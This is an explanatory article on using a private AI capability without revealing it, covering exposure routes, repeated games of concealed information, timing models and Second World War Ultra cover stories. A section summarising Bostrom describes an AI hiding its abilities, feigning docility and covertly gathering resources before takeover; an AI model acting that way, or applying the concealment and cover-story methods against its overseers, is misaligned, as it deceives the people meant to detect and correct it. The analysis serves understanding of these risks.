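# Using a private AI advantage without revealing it

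## What is a private AI advantage, and why does using it reveal it?

A private AI advantage is an AI capability that one group can use and its rivals cannot, whether or not those rivals know it exists. The group may be a company, a government agency, a criminal gang, or a handful of people inside one. The capability might be a model that finds software flaws faster than anyone else's, or one that forecasts prices slightly better than the market does. It brings influence only when its holder acts on it, and acting leaves evidence. Exposure means what outsiders learn about a capability from its use, including that it exists, who has it, what it does or how it works.

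The problem is older than AI. Codebreakers face it whenever they want to act on a message they were not supposed to read. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied it for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. A state that exploits such a flaw may well be unable to exploit it again, so it has to decide whether using it now is worth losing it.

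"Private" and "secret" are different properties. A locked laboratory that everybody has heard of still gives its owner something that rivals lack.

### Three secrets

The holder of a private AI advantage has up to three things to hide: that the capability exists, that it was used to produce a particular result, and how it works. Revealing one does not necessarily reveal the others.

Suppose an engineering firm trains a model that estimates the cost of tunnels far more accurately than its competitors can. It uses the model to price bids and tells nobody. Then an estimator mentions the model at a conference dinner. Competitors now know the model exists, but they don't know which bids the firm priced with it or how to build one themselves.

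Or suppose the estimator keeps quiet, but a city transport department notices that an appendix to one bid reads like machine-written text. Half the industry uses chatbots for paperwork, so the department assumes the firm used an off-the-shelf product. It has learned that AI had a part in this bid, but not that the firm has anything unusual.

The method can also leak on its own. One of the firm's engineers gives a talk on training cost models from old site diaries. Researchers at a rival like the idea and copy it, without suspecting that the speaker's employer has a working system or that their own company lost a contract because of it in March.

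Only the last of these losses ends the advantage, because the rival can then build its own model. Theft of the model would also end it. When outsiders learn that the capability exists, or detect its use, the firm still has something they lack, but they start to behave differently towards the firm. Losing one secret also makes the others harder to keep, because competitors who have heard of the model will look more closely at every bid the firm wins.

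### Five routes of exposure

The most direct evidence is whatever the user leaves with the target, such as code on a machine, a forged document or a crashed drone. Analysts can keep it, take it apart and compare it with others. In a cyber attack, the code left behind may be most of the secret, because analysts can use it to find the flaw it exploits. AI outputs usually reveal less. A bid for a tunnel contract doesn't contain the model that priced it, so a rival could learn from a hundred bids how good the model is, but not how the firm trained it. This protection is weaker where a rival can collect outputs in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

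Results can reveal a capability even when nobody recovers an artefact. In the last days of 2016, an anonymous player called "Master" began beating the world's best professionals at the board game Go on public servers. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Master won 60 games in a row within a week. Even a player with a 90 per cent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about once in 550 attempts. The Next Web (2017) reported that a Chinese newspaper suggested Master might be an updated AlphaGo, the Go program of Google's AI company DeepMind. According to the same report, a DeepMind engineer then said so in a public chatroom, and the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed it. The newspaper's guess was easy because AlphaGo was already famous.

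AlphaGo's first victory over a professional, by contrast, took place in private. It won all five games of a match against the European champion, Fan Hui, at DeepMind's London headquarters in October 2015. Outsiders could not see these wins accumulate, because DeepMind disclosed the match only on 27 January 2016, to coincide with a scientific paper.

If an ordinary engineering firm wins half the contests it enters and a firm with the tunnel model wins nine in ten, each win multiplies the odds that a firm has the model by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each loss divides them by five. Ten straight wins multiply the odds by about 357. A rival who started at a thousand to one against would end at roughly three to one against, worried but not convinced. Even that may be too much worry if the rival has been watching a whole industry, since among a thousand ordinary firms, one, on average, will win ten in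 a row by luck. The rival also can't learn much about the cause from a run of wins, because bribery or a gifted estimator would produce one too. Results mostly raise a suspicion that other evidence has to settle, as the engineer in the chatroom settled it for Master.

Intermediaries hold a good deal of that other evidence. Few actions go straight from actor to target. Money passes through banks and brokers, messages through platforms and telephone companies, and computation often through a cloud company or a model provider, the company that runs an AI model and can see how customers use it. Each of these keeps records for its own reasons. An intermediary can connect events that the separate people affected would see as unrelated, and its records make it possible to search back in time once somebody becomes suspicious. A group that owns its model and its computers avoids a model provider's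 scrutiny, but it still needs a bank.

Insiders can also reveal a private AI advantage by talking about it. If each of 200 insiders had a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet for a year, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be about 13 per cent. In practice, their decisions are linked, because fear of dismissal can silence everyone and shared alarm can prompt many to talk at once. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, hold models far more powerful than those they have released. The sources revealed that the models exist and roughly how powerful they are, but very little that would help a competitor build one. As AI takes over insiders' work, fewer people are left who could talk, a possibility that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raised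 about secret weapons research.

Finally, a capability may need resources that outsiders can see, such as buildings, electricity, chips or a burst of hiring. Developers now train the strongest models in data centres that anyone can photograph from the air. But a photograph does not show whether the machines inside are serving customers, training next year's product or running something the owner wants to keep secret. In 2014 a commenter under *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, needs no conspicuous infrastructure. The commenter said that a state could hide its researchers in a basement, and that one more server farm would surprise nobody. The point about server farms has held up better than the one about the basement. A small specialised model, like the one for tunnels, might leave no visible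 trace at all.

### Who learns, and what they can do about it

How much an exposure costs depends on who receives the information.

| Who learns | Usual evidence | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Artefacts; their own losses | Repair the weakness, stop dealing with the user, sue, retaliate |
| Competitors | Results; former staff; visible spending | Invest more, hire the user's people, avoid contests they expect to lose |
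| Regulators | Intermediaries' records; whistleblowers; required reports | Demand documents, fine the user, restrict or forbid the use |
| Imitators | Outputs; published methods; talk | Build a version of their own, perhaps cheaper or narrower |

Information does not flow freely between these groups. A target that has lost money or been made to look foolish may say nothing, so its competitors and the user's learn nothing. Regulators, unlike competitors, can compel a bank to open its books, but they generally need a reason to start looking. Imitators care least about any particular case. Just knowing that something is possible helps them, because it means that an attempt to reproduce it could succeed.

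Some responses require hardly any knowledge. In another exchange under *Superintelligence 8*, participants discussed a share-trading AI that gathers a significant part of the world's wealth. One feared the power this would give the AI's owners. Another answered that the world would close the stock markets for good before it tolerated such dominance by a single actor. That is probably an exaggeration, but people could shut the market in which the AI was winning without understanding the AI, or even being sure that AI was involved.

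### Bostrom's covert and overt phases

The book behind that discussion, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), contains an early statement of the idea that secrecy ends when large-scale action begins. In his scenario, the secret-keeper is itself an AI that wants to seize power in a world where it has no equal, and it hides from everyone, including its own programmers.

Bostrom divided the scenario into four phases, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself with their help. Second, the AI becomes better than the researchers at AI design, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, during covert preparation, it works out a long-term plan, conceals how capable it has become, pretends to be docile and gathers resources, perhaps by breaking into computers or earning money online. Fourth, overt implementation begins when the AI is strong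 enough that it no longer needs secrecy.

On this account, a scheming AI stays covert until it is strong enough that discovery can no longer harm it. Before that point, people who discovered it could still switch it off, so a patient schemer avoids doing anything conspicuous. A human group with a private AI advantage would have the same reason to wait.

Such a group may not be able to wait undetected, because covert preparation already involves a lot of use. Break-ins leave artefacts, online earnings pass through payment companies, and human helpers can talk. Bostrom largely stipulated this problem away by saying that his AI does not adopt a plan so stupid that people today can foresee its failure. That is a fair assumption about a superintelligence. Bostrom counted a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The owner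 of a somewhat better tunnel model has no such lead, and so can't assume that others will fail to foresee the flaws in a plan.

The threshold may also be out of reach. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. If Davis is right, many holders of an advantage will never be strong enough to stop hiding, and will keep risking exposure each time they act. The line between the phases is also less clear than their names suggest. Bostrom allowed for an AI that hijacks political processes, subtly manipulates financial markets or biases the flow of information, and it could do any of these on a large scale without openly declaring itself.

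*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI-related threats, describes a similar scenario. A company's leaders use increasingly strong AI for research and come to trust it because it keeps producing breakthroughs, until the system has enough influence to take over. The paper considers this particular scenario quite unlikely, but still recommends intervening before automated research sets off rapid progress in AI. To do that, a government has to notice the activity while it is still confined to the company.

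### What the public already knows

In late 2026 the leading developers have stronger models than they sell, and they have largely said so themselves. In August Anthropic described an unreleased model called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than the company's best Mythos model, staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic has no plans to release it. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* reports that OpenAI made Astra known before release through solutions to ten unsolved mathematical problems, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated the system to politicians and regulators in Washington. Mills found that by November people in and around both companies were debating whether to keep future models entirely internal.

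These companies protect existence the least of the three secrets and guard the method more closely. When Anthropic published a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it blacked out some passages in the public version but showed them to its technical staff and some outside reviewers. Particular uses stay hidden almost by default. Outsiders know that Model 2 writes code at Anthropic, for example, but they cannot tell whether it wrote a given line.

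Even a model's existence becomes public only after a delay. Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), so a model finished just after one report could be used inside the company for some time before the next. Hedge funds and intelligence services publish no such reports.

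## How much of a secret advantage is it worth using?

The engineering firm with the tunnel model could use it to price every bid, only the most valuable ones, or none. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this kind of choice in reports they wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports cover contests in which one side knows something the other doesn't, but the other side can see what it does.

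### A game in which moves give information away

Their simplest game has two players and two possible states of the world, a and b. A fair coin flip picks the state, which then stays fixed. The informed player learns the result, but her opponent, the watcher, does not. In each round, she chooses a row of a payoff table while he chooses a column, and the state determines which table applies. Whatever she gains, he loses. He sees her moves but not the payoffs, so her moves are his only evidence about the state. Both players care about their average payoff over a very long run of rounds.

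The watcher knows from the start that she has private information, so she can hide only what that information is. It is as if the tunnel firm's competitors all knew about the model and were trying to work out its estimates from the firm's bids.

Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through three examples, and the best policy is different in each.

In the first game, the most she can get is 0. She loses 1 if she plays Bottom in state a while he plays Right, or Top in state b while he plays Left. She avoids both losses by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. Her move reveals the state to him after one round, but he can't use it to make her lose. Making full use of her information therefore gives her 0 in every round.

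In the second game, she wins 1 if the state is a and they play Top and Left, or if it is b and they play Bottom and Right. Every other outcome gives her 0. If she again plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b, she earns 1/2 on average in the first round, when he has to guess. But her move reveals the state, and from then on he can pick the column that gives her nothing. If she instead ignores what she knows and tosses a coin between the rows in every round, he learns nothing and she earns 1/4 a round on average. After two rounds of hiding, she has earned as much as full use of her knowledge can guarantee over any number of rounds, and each later round adds another 1/4.

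The third example gives the watcher an extra column.

| Her move | State a: Left | State a: Middle | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Middle | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If he knows the state, he plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and she gets 0. If she hides it completely, he plays Right, where her gains in one state cancel her losses in the other, so she still gets 0.

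She does better by revealing a little. In state a, she commits to Top for the whole game with probability 3/4 and to Bottom with probability 1/4. In state b, she reverses these probabilities. His belief that the state is a starts at 1/2, then rises to 3/4 if he sees Top or falls to 1/4 if he sees Bottom. After seeing Top, he loses an average of 3 a round if he plays Left and 1 if he plays Middle or Right. He can't lose less than that, so she is guaranteed an average of 1 a round. The plan works because she sometimes commits to the wrong row, which leaves him too unsure to act on what he has seen.

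### The "cav u" theorem

Aumann and Maschler found a single rule that covers all three cases. Let p be the probability that the watcher gives to state a, and let u(p) be the average payoff that the informed player can guarantee if she ignores her information. As the number of rounds n grows, the value of the game to her approaches "cav u", the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u:

lim vₙ(p) = cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), where Σ λₛ pₛ = p, the weights λₛ are not negative, and Σ λₛ = 1.

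She decides once how much to reveal, and then ignores what she knows. Her decision splits the watcher's belief p into several possible beliefs pₛ, which must average out to p. In the first example, u(p) is −p(1 − p), which is highest at 0 and 1, so she reveals everything. In the second, u(p) is p(1 − p), and she reveals nothing because any split would lower the average of u. In the third, u has two peaks of height 1, at 1/4 and 3/4, with a dip to 0 between them. The watcher's belief starts in the dip, and she splits it between the two peaks.

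She can't do better because using her information moves the watcher's belief, and the average movement per round has to shrink as the game gets longer. A rational watcher's belief tomorrow is, on average, his belief today, and it must stay between 0 and 1. If it starts at 1/2, the bound in Renault's proof limits its average movement to 0.05 a round over 100 rounds and 0.005 over 10,000. In most rounds of a long game, she can therefore make almost no use of what she knows.

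Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) showed in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that she can still guarantee cav u, and no more, under any objective that depends only on the long run. She still needs to reveal information only once, at the beginning. Their result does not cover discounted payoffs, where early rounds count for more, and impatience can reverse the advice. In the second example, if each round is worth less than half as much as the one before, using everything at once is better than hiding forever. A company that expects its rivals to catch up soon is impatient in this sense.

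The theorem also assumes that the watcher knows the informed player's strategy, including the probability that she plays the wrong row, which he needs to update his belief correctly. A rival who has never heard of the tunnel model is much less able to do this, so the firm could use the model more heavily against him than cav u suggests.

### People use what they know

*Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports a test of the theory at the University of Strasbourg in June 2007. The experimenters adjusted the payoffs in the three games so that nobody could lose points. Each pair of subjects played 20 games together in the same roles, four of each length from one to five rounds. Subjects saw the state and their payoffs only when a game ended. They earned one euro per point of their average score over three games drawn at random.

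Thirty-three pairs played the hiding game, which used the payoffs from Renault's second example multiplied by ten. In a control version, neither player knew the state. The subjects knew how long each game would last, so an informed player could hide her information until the last round and use it then, when the watcher could no longer respond. This plan is optimal in games of up to three rounds and very nearly optimal in games of four or five.

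| Rounds in the game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted average payoff to the informed player | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Observed average payoff | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Observed payoff in the control, without information | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |
| First moves that gave the state away | 97% | 89% | 79% | 73% | 58% |

Before the last round, informed players should have made the telltale move (Top in one state, Bottom in the other) about half the time, as if they knew nothing. They made it between 58 and 89 per cent of the time. Control subjects, who didn't know the state, made it between 43 and 57 per cent of the time. In a game where the right policy was to use the information fully, informed players made the telltale move at least 94 per cent of the time.

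They partly understood the danger. They held back more in longer games, where revealing their advantage early would hurt them more, and less as the end approached. In five-round games, the share of telltale moves rose each round, from 58 per cent to 71, 74, 85 and 98 per cent.

Overuse reduced the informed players' earnings less than it should have, because the watchers also played imperfectly. After an unbroken run of telltale moves, a perfect watcher would have taken all 10 points in the next round, while the real ones averaged about 8.5. Informed players therefore still earned more than the uninformed controls at every length. Five rounds played for a few euros are very different from a company's decision to keep a model secret for years. To prevent overuse, a company can also do something these subjects couldn't, which is to write down a rule about when to use the model and keep the estimates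 away from whoever prices the other bids.

### When the secret keeps changing

So far the informed player has known one fact that never changes. But many AI capabilities produce new information each time they are used. The tunnel model makes a new estimate for every tunnel, and the price of the last one may be a poor guide to the cost of the next.

Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* extends Aumann and Maschler's game to states that change at random between rounds. If a new coin toss picks the state every round, the informed player can always use everything she knows, because the state her move reveals doesn't help the watcher predict the next one.

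*On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2006) works out what happens in between, using the payoffs of the second example. Let r be the chance that the state stays the same from one round to the next. For r between 1/2 and 2/3, the game is worth r/(4r − 1) a round to the informed player. The value is 0.5 when every state is a fresh coin toss (r = 1/2), 0.4 when r is 2/3, about 0.35 when r is about 0.76, and 0.25 when the state never changes (r = 1).

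For r up to 2/3, her best strategy is to earn as much as she can in the current round while keeping the watcher indifferent between his two columns, so she does not always make the telltale move. At r = 2/3, for example, she uses her information fully when he thinks the states equally likely, and earns 1/2 on average. Her move reveals the state, so he gives it a 2/3 chance of being the same in the next round. If it is the same, she makes the telltale move only half the time. If it has changed, she always makes the move that fits the new state. This earns her 1/3 on average, and two times in three it brings his belief back to even. Over the long run, his beliefs are even in two-fifths of the rounds and uneven in the other three-fifths, so she averages 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.4 per round.

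The information that the informed player reveals loses value over time because the state may change. As *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) explains, the watcher's belief about the state drifts back towards the long-run average. She can use more of her advantage when this drift is faster.

Some information can stay true after the rest is out of date. Renault gives an example with three states, in which the world either switches back and forth between a and b or stays in c permanently. Revealing that it is in a today does little harm by next month, but revealing that it will never be in c does permanent harm. The tunnel firm has both kinds of secret. Its estimate for one tunnel is soon out of date, but the fact that it estimates better than everyone else stays true. Competitors may learn nothing about the next price from each bid, but the bid may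 still add to the run of wins that makes them suspect the firm is using a model.

### More than one opponent

A capability that works against one rival usually works against others, and those rivals may watch each other's contests. *Information spillover in multiple zero-sum games* (Pahl, 2023) studies an informed player who faces two opponents at once, each of whom can see the moves in both games.

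In his first example, the same coin toss sets the state in both contests. One contest is Renault's second example, where she should hide and earn 1/4. The other is Renault's third, where she should reveal a little and earn 1. If the opponents could not see each other's games, she would earn 1.25 in total. But the opponent she should hide from also sees what she reveals in the other contest, and his belief moves to 3/4 or 1/4. Hiding from him then earns her only 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and her total falls to about 1.19.

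Pahl found that the informed player can avoid this loss if her opponent in the partial-revelation game cooperates. She plays Top in every round, whatever the state, and he alternates between Right and Middle. She receives 2 and 0 in turn in state a, or −2 and 4 in state b, which averages 1 either way. Her moves reveal nothing about the state, so the other game is still worth 1/4. If he departs from the pattern, she returns to partial revelation, where he would also lose 1 a round, so he gains nothing by refusing. But she can't force him to cooperate, and on her own she can guarantee only the lower total.

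In another of his examples, no arrangement helps. She faces two opponents, and the first has no influence on her payoff. She gains 1 if her row matches the state and loses 1 if it doesn't, so against this opponent full use is worth 1 and hiding is worth nothing. But full use also reveals the state to the second opponent, so she loses the 1/4 she would have earned by hiding it from him. In every equilibrium she gets 1 instead of 1.25.

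The second case is more worrying for the holder of a private AI advantage, because a use that looks harmless can hurt the holder in a later negotiation. The tunnel firm might use its model to bid on a public contract, where the losers can do nothing once the award is made, and then negotiate with a drilling subcontractor. If the subcontractor can read the winning bid, it learns roughly what the firm expects the job to cost and can use that to negotiate a higher price.

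### Waiting for a better occasion

Every round of these games counts equally, but a tunnel under a capital city is worth more to the firm than a drain under a car park. Axelrod and Iliev built their model around this difference. The owner of a secret resource sees the current stakes, s, and uses the resource only if s is at least a threshold, T. G(T) is the average of the stakes when the owner uses it.

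Two probabilities describe how long the resource lasts. Stealth, S, is the chance that it remains usable after the owner uses it. Persistence, P, is the chance that it remains usable if the owner leaves it alone. A discount factor, w, makes next year's gains worth less than this year's. The value of the resource, V, is then what it brings if used plus what it is worth if saved, each weighted by how often it happens:

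V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Collecting the terms in V on one side and dividing gives the formula:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrated it with a die. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and w is 0.9. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, using the advantage halves its chance of survival. An owner with a threshold of 3 uses it in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time. The top of the formula is then 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so V is 5.77, the highest value any threshold gives.

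| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.8, S = 0.4 | 5.47 | 5.75 | **5.77** | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |
| Higher stealth: P = 0.8, S = 0.7 | **9.46** | 9.39 | 8.82 | 7.69 | 5.91 | 3.39 |
| Higher persistence: P = 1, S = 0.4 | 5.47 | 6.06 | 6.52 | **6.76** | 6.55 | 5.26 |

Higher stealth lowers the best threshold, because each use puts less at risk. Higher persistence raises it, because the owner of a resource that keeps well can wait for a better occasion. Acting now is worthwhile if s is at least w(P − S)V, the expected future value that the owner gives up by acting. In the first row, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so the owner should act when s is 3 but not when it is 2.

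Careful timing adds little here. An owner who acts every year, whatever the stakes, gets 5.47, only 5 per cent less than the best policy. One who waits for a six gets about half of what was available. Waiting helps more when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev also considered a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same P and S, the best policy is to wait for at least 8, which is worth about 20.3, compared with 16.4 for acting every year. When the stakes never vary, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, waiting has no benefit.

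Persistence (P) may be high for software flaws. Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. A lead in AI is likely to persist less, since competitors keep training better models whether or not the leader uses its own. If they will probably catch up within a year, P is low and the formula implies that the leader should use its advantage at once, even for small gains.

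### Losses, runs of high stakes and quieter use

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin objected that the stakes in this model are too vague to measure and that people in a tense political situation see every decision as high-stakes. They also objected that the model leaves out the losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany found that somebody had bugged Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

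The model can easily account for the second objection. In the die example, each use ends the secret with probability 0.6. If the owner also incurs a penalty of 5 when that happens, the expected penalty is 3 per use. The best threshold then rises from 3 to 4, and the value of the resource falls from 5.77 to 2.17. A company that expects a fine or a lawsuit therefore has reason to be more patient than one that expects only to lose its lead.

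Paulson and Griffin's own model replaces the stakes with gains and losses that change over time. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should deploy the weapon immediately or never, since waiting brings no better opportunity. When they made the gains change by random steps instead, the best date varied widely. It was usually the last of the ten simulated periods when the steps were small, and much earlier when they were large. However, they picked the best date in each simulation after seeing all ten periods, which no real owner can do.

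They were also right that stakes are correlated from year to year. A war or a takeover battle can keep them high for months, so an owner who sees high stakes today should expect high stakes tomorrow. That makes a surviving resource more valuable just when the temptation to use it is greatest, which a single fixed threshold can't account for.

Treating S as a fixed number is another simplification, since Aumann and Maschler's informed player chooses how much each move reveals. Real owners have some of that freedom. The tunnel firm can bid slightly above the price its model recommends to make its wins look less remarkable. In the die example, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.6 on a single occasion is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 5.77, or about 1.04. An owner therefore does slightly better by accepting a gain of 4 instead of 5 if that raises stealth by the same amount.

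## Can a cover story protect a secret that is used heavily?

The tunnel firm can make its wins less impressive, or it can give its competitors a cover story, which is a false but believable explanation for results that a secret capability produced. The best-documented example comes from Ultra, the British name for intelligence from the more important Axis ciphers of the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that the Germans had enciphered on Enigma machines and, later, on more complex teleprinter machines. At the peak they read about 90,000 messages a month.

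Each use of Ultra put the whole source at risk. Wartime rules for handling it, since released by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned that one ill-considered action could lead the enemy to change its systems, which would deprive the Allies of intelligence on every front. A commander who used Ultra carelessly to sink a convoy would get credit for the sinking, but every commander would share the loss if the enemy changed its systems. It was therefore unwise to let each commander decide when to use the intelligence.

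### A sighting for every ship

Axis forces in North Africa depended on supplies shipped across the Mediterranean, and decrypts gave the British the routes and sailing times. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, wrote in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that commanders first sent an aircraft or submarine to where it would see the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew radioed a sighting report, which the Germans and Italians intercepted. The attack could begin only after that. Commanders also sent two or three searches to other areas, so that crews would not wonder why a single search always found the ships.

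At two or three points in the war, the British sank 40 to 60 per cent of the ships on this route. Each sinking had an ordinary explanation, but the British forces in the area were too small to explain the total. According to Hinsley, the enemy assumed that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

These figures are approximate. In an earlier lecture with the same title, Hinsley (1992) said that losses rose from 20 to 50 per cent of ships during the British offensive of late 1941, and put them at 45 per cent of cargo in October 1942. A letter in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* corrects his 1993 claim that Bletchley knew in advance of every German spy who reached Britain. Bletchley did not begin reading the spies' Enigma messages until more than a year after the first spy arrived.

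The cover story hid the codebreaking but couldn't hide the sunken ships. The Germans reacted to their losses by strengthening their air force in the Mediterranean and sending U-boats (submarines) there. Hinsley judged that by the end of 1941 these measures had neutralised Malta and cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts. The British lost most of the benefit of their codebreaking for several months, even though it stayed secret.

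### The convoys that nobody saw

In the Atlantic, the British at first used Ultra mainly to steer convoys away from U-boats. Hinsley reported that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941 and 120,000 a month in the rest of the year, although by then Germany had more of them at sea. By one estimate, the rerouting saved about 350 ships.

The British could use a reconnaissance plane to explain how they had found a ship, but they could not stage an event to explain why a U-boat had found no convoy. The German command could see that sightings of convoys were falling even as the number of U-boats rose. The British therefore needed one explanation for the whole pattern, and chose radar. They instructed their airmen to tell German interrogators that Allied radar could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They also spread the story through letters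 that captured U-boat crews wrote home.

No radar could do that, because seawater absorbs radio waves. But Allied radar really was improving. According to the U.S. Navy's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3*, Allied aircraft received radar sets with a 10-centimetre wavelength in February and March 1943. German warning receivers could not detect them, and sightings of U-boats and attacks on them gradually increased. The Germans recovered a similar set from a bomber shot down at Rotterdam. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, then wrote in his war diary that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the Allies seemed to be locating his boats mainly by airborne radar. The discovery supported the cover story, but it also makes it hard to know how much the lie contributed to that belief.

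### What the covers cost

Waiting for a sighting gave some ships time to reach port. Nobody has a reliable count of them. The loss may have been smaller than it sounds, because Hinsley described commanders who knew of seventeen ships and had to choose which five to attack first, so attacks on the other twelve would have been delayed anyway.

In the Atlantic, Allied forces that knew a U-boat's position usually held back until a search plane could appear to find it by luck. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's submarine tracking room, had watched his British counterparts use Ultra sparingly, according to HistoryNet. The Allies relaxed this policy in the summer of 1943, when they attacked the places where U-boats met to refuel. The attacks helped cripple the U-boat fleet but also gave the Germans some of their best evidence that somebody was reading their messages.

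Occasionally there was no time to arrange a cover story. When five ships carrying essential supplies left Naples at a critical moment, Churchill himself had to decide whether to attack without a sighting. The British sank all five, which made the Germans suspicious. The Allies then sent a radio message congratulating an imaginary spy in Naples on his success, and by some accounts the Germans decrypted and believed it.

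Disguising the source also made true information less convincing. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) describes how generals received summaries of decrypts under a prefix that suggested an individual spy. Britain told the Soviet Union that the summaries it received came from senior German officers passing news through Switzerland. Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, received some information from Enigma without learning its source. He dismissed orders to bomb oil plants as a "panacea", partly because he didn't know how good the evidence behind them was.

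The German raid on Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, which killed 507 civilians, is by far the largest loss that people attribute to Ultra. In the popular story, Churchill knew the target in advance and let the city burn because defending it would have exposed the codebreaking. *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to three books from 1974 and 1976, which contradict one another. In one, the intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham telephoned the news to Downing Street on the afternoon of the raid, while in another Churchill had already known for two days.

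The records do not show that Churchill chose to leave Coventry undefended to protect the secret of the decrypts. Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, found that decrypts had revealed a large raid called "Moonlight Sonata" but not where it would fall. Air intelligence listed five possible areas, all in or near London and the south-east. A captured pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham, but analysts doubted him. Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest report, so he turned his car round and spent the night on the Air Ministry roof, waiting for an attack on London. Once German radio beams revealed the target, Britain sent bombers to attack the airfields in France, fighters to patrol over Coventry, and fire engines to the city from surrounding towns.

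The best evidence for the story is a decrypt from 12 November that, according to McIver, mentioned a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. But it didn't refer to Moonlight Sonata, and analysts failed to connect the two. Gilbert and McIver both wrote for a magazine devoted to Churchill, which has an interest in his reputation. However, they relied on official files and a diary one of his secretaries kept at the time, while Winterbotham wrote from memory more than thirty years later.

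### Why the Germans cleared Enigma

The Germans had good evidence from the first weeks of the war that Enigma was insecure. In 1939 they captured Polish files that contained decrypted German messages, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a secret study that the NSA released in 2007. Further warnings followed.

| When | What the Germans learned | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Polish codebreakers had read German messages | Careless operators and a weak procedure, which they changed |
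| September 1941 | A British submarine appeared at a secret U-boat meeting place in the Cape Verde islands | The attack was too clumsy for anyone who had read the plan |
| Early 1943 | Convoys kept avoiding groups of U-boats | Radar, and French agents who watched the ports |
| August 1943 | Allied forces came to every U-boat rendezvous for about a week, and a spy in Washington reported that the Allies were reading U-boat orders | Radar and treason |

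German investigators mostly asked whether the enemy could have captured or bought the daily settings. In 1940 Erhard Maertens, a naval signals officer, listed four things that would all have to happen before a sunken U-boat could compromise Enigma, and judged the combination impossible. Even if he was right about that U-boat, he had ruled out only one way of reading the messages. Bletchley used captured papers too, but it combined them with machines that searched for each day's settings. German experts realised that such machines might work but doubted that anybody would build them on the necessary scale.

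The senior German cryptographers who were best placed to correct this mistake had approved Enigma themselves, and Meyer suggests that they were reluctant to believe a few young Polish mathematicians could break a cipher that they themselves could not. The Polish officers whom the Germans questioned were too senior to know how the method worked. The German armed services also kept secrets from one another. The navy apparently never learned about the Polish decrypts, and the high command's cipher experts never saw the spy's report from Washington.

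Britain and the United States made the same mistake. Germany was reading a cipher that their navies used for convoys. According to *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, the Allies feared this in February 1943 but did not establish it until May.

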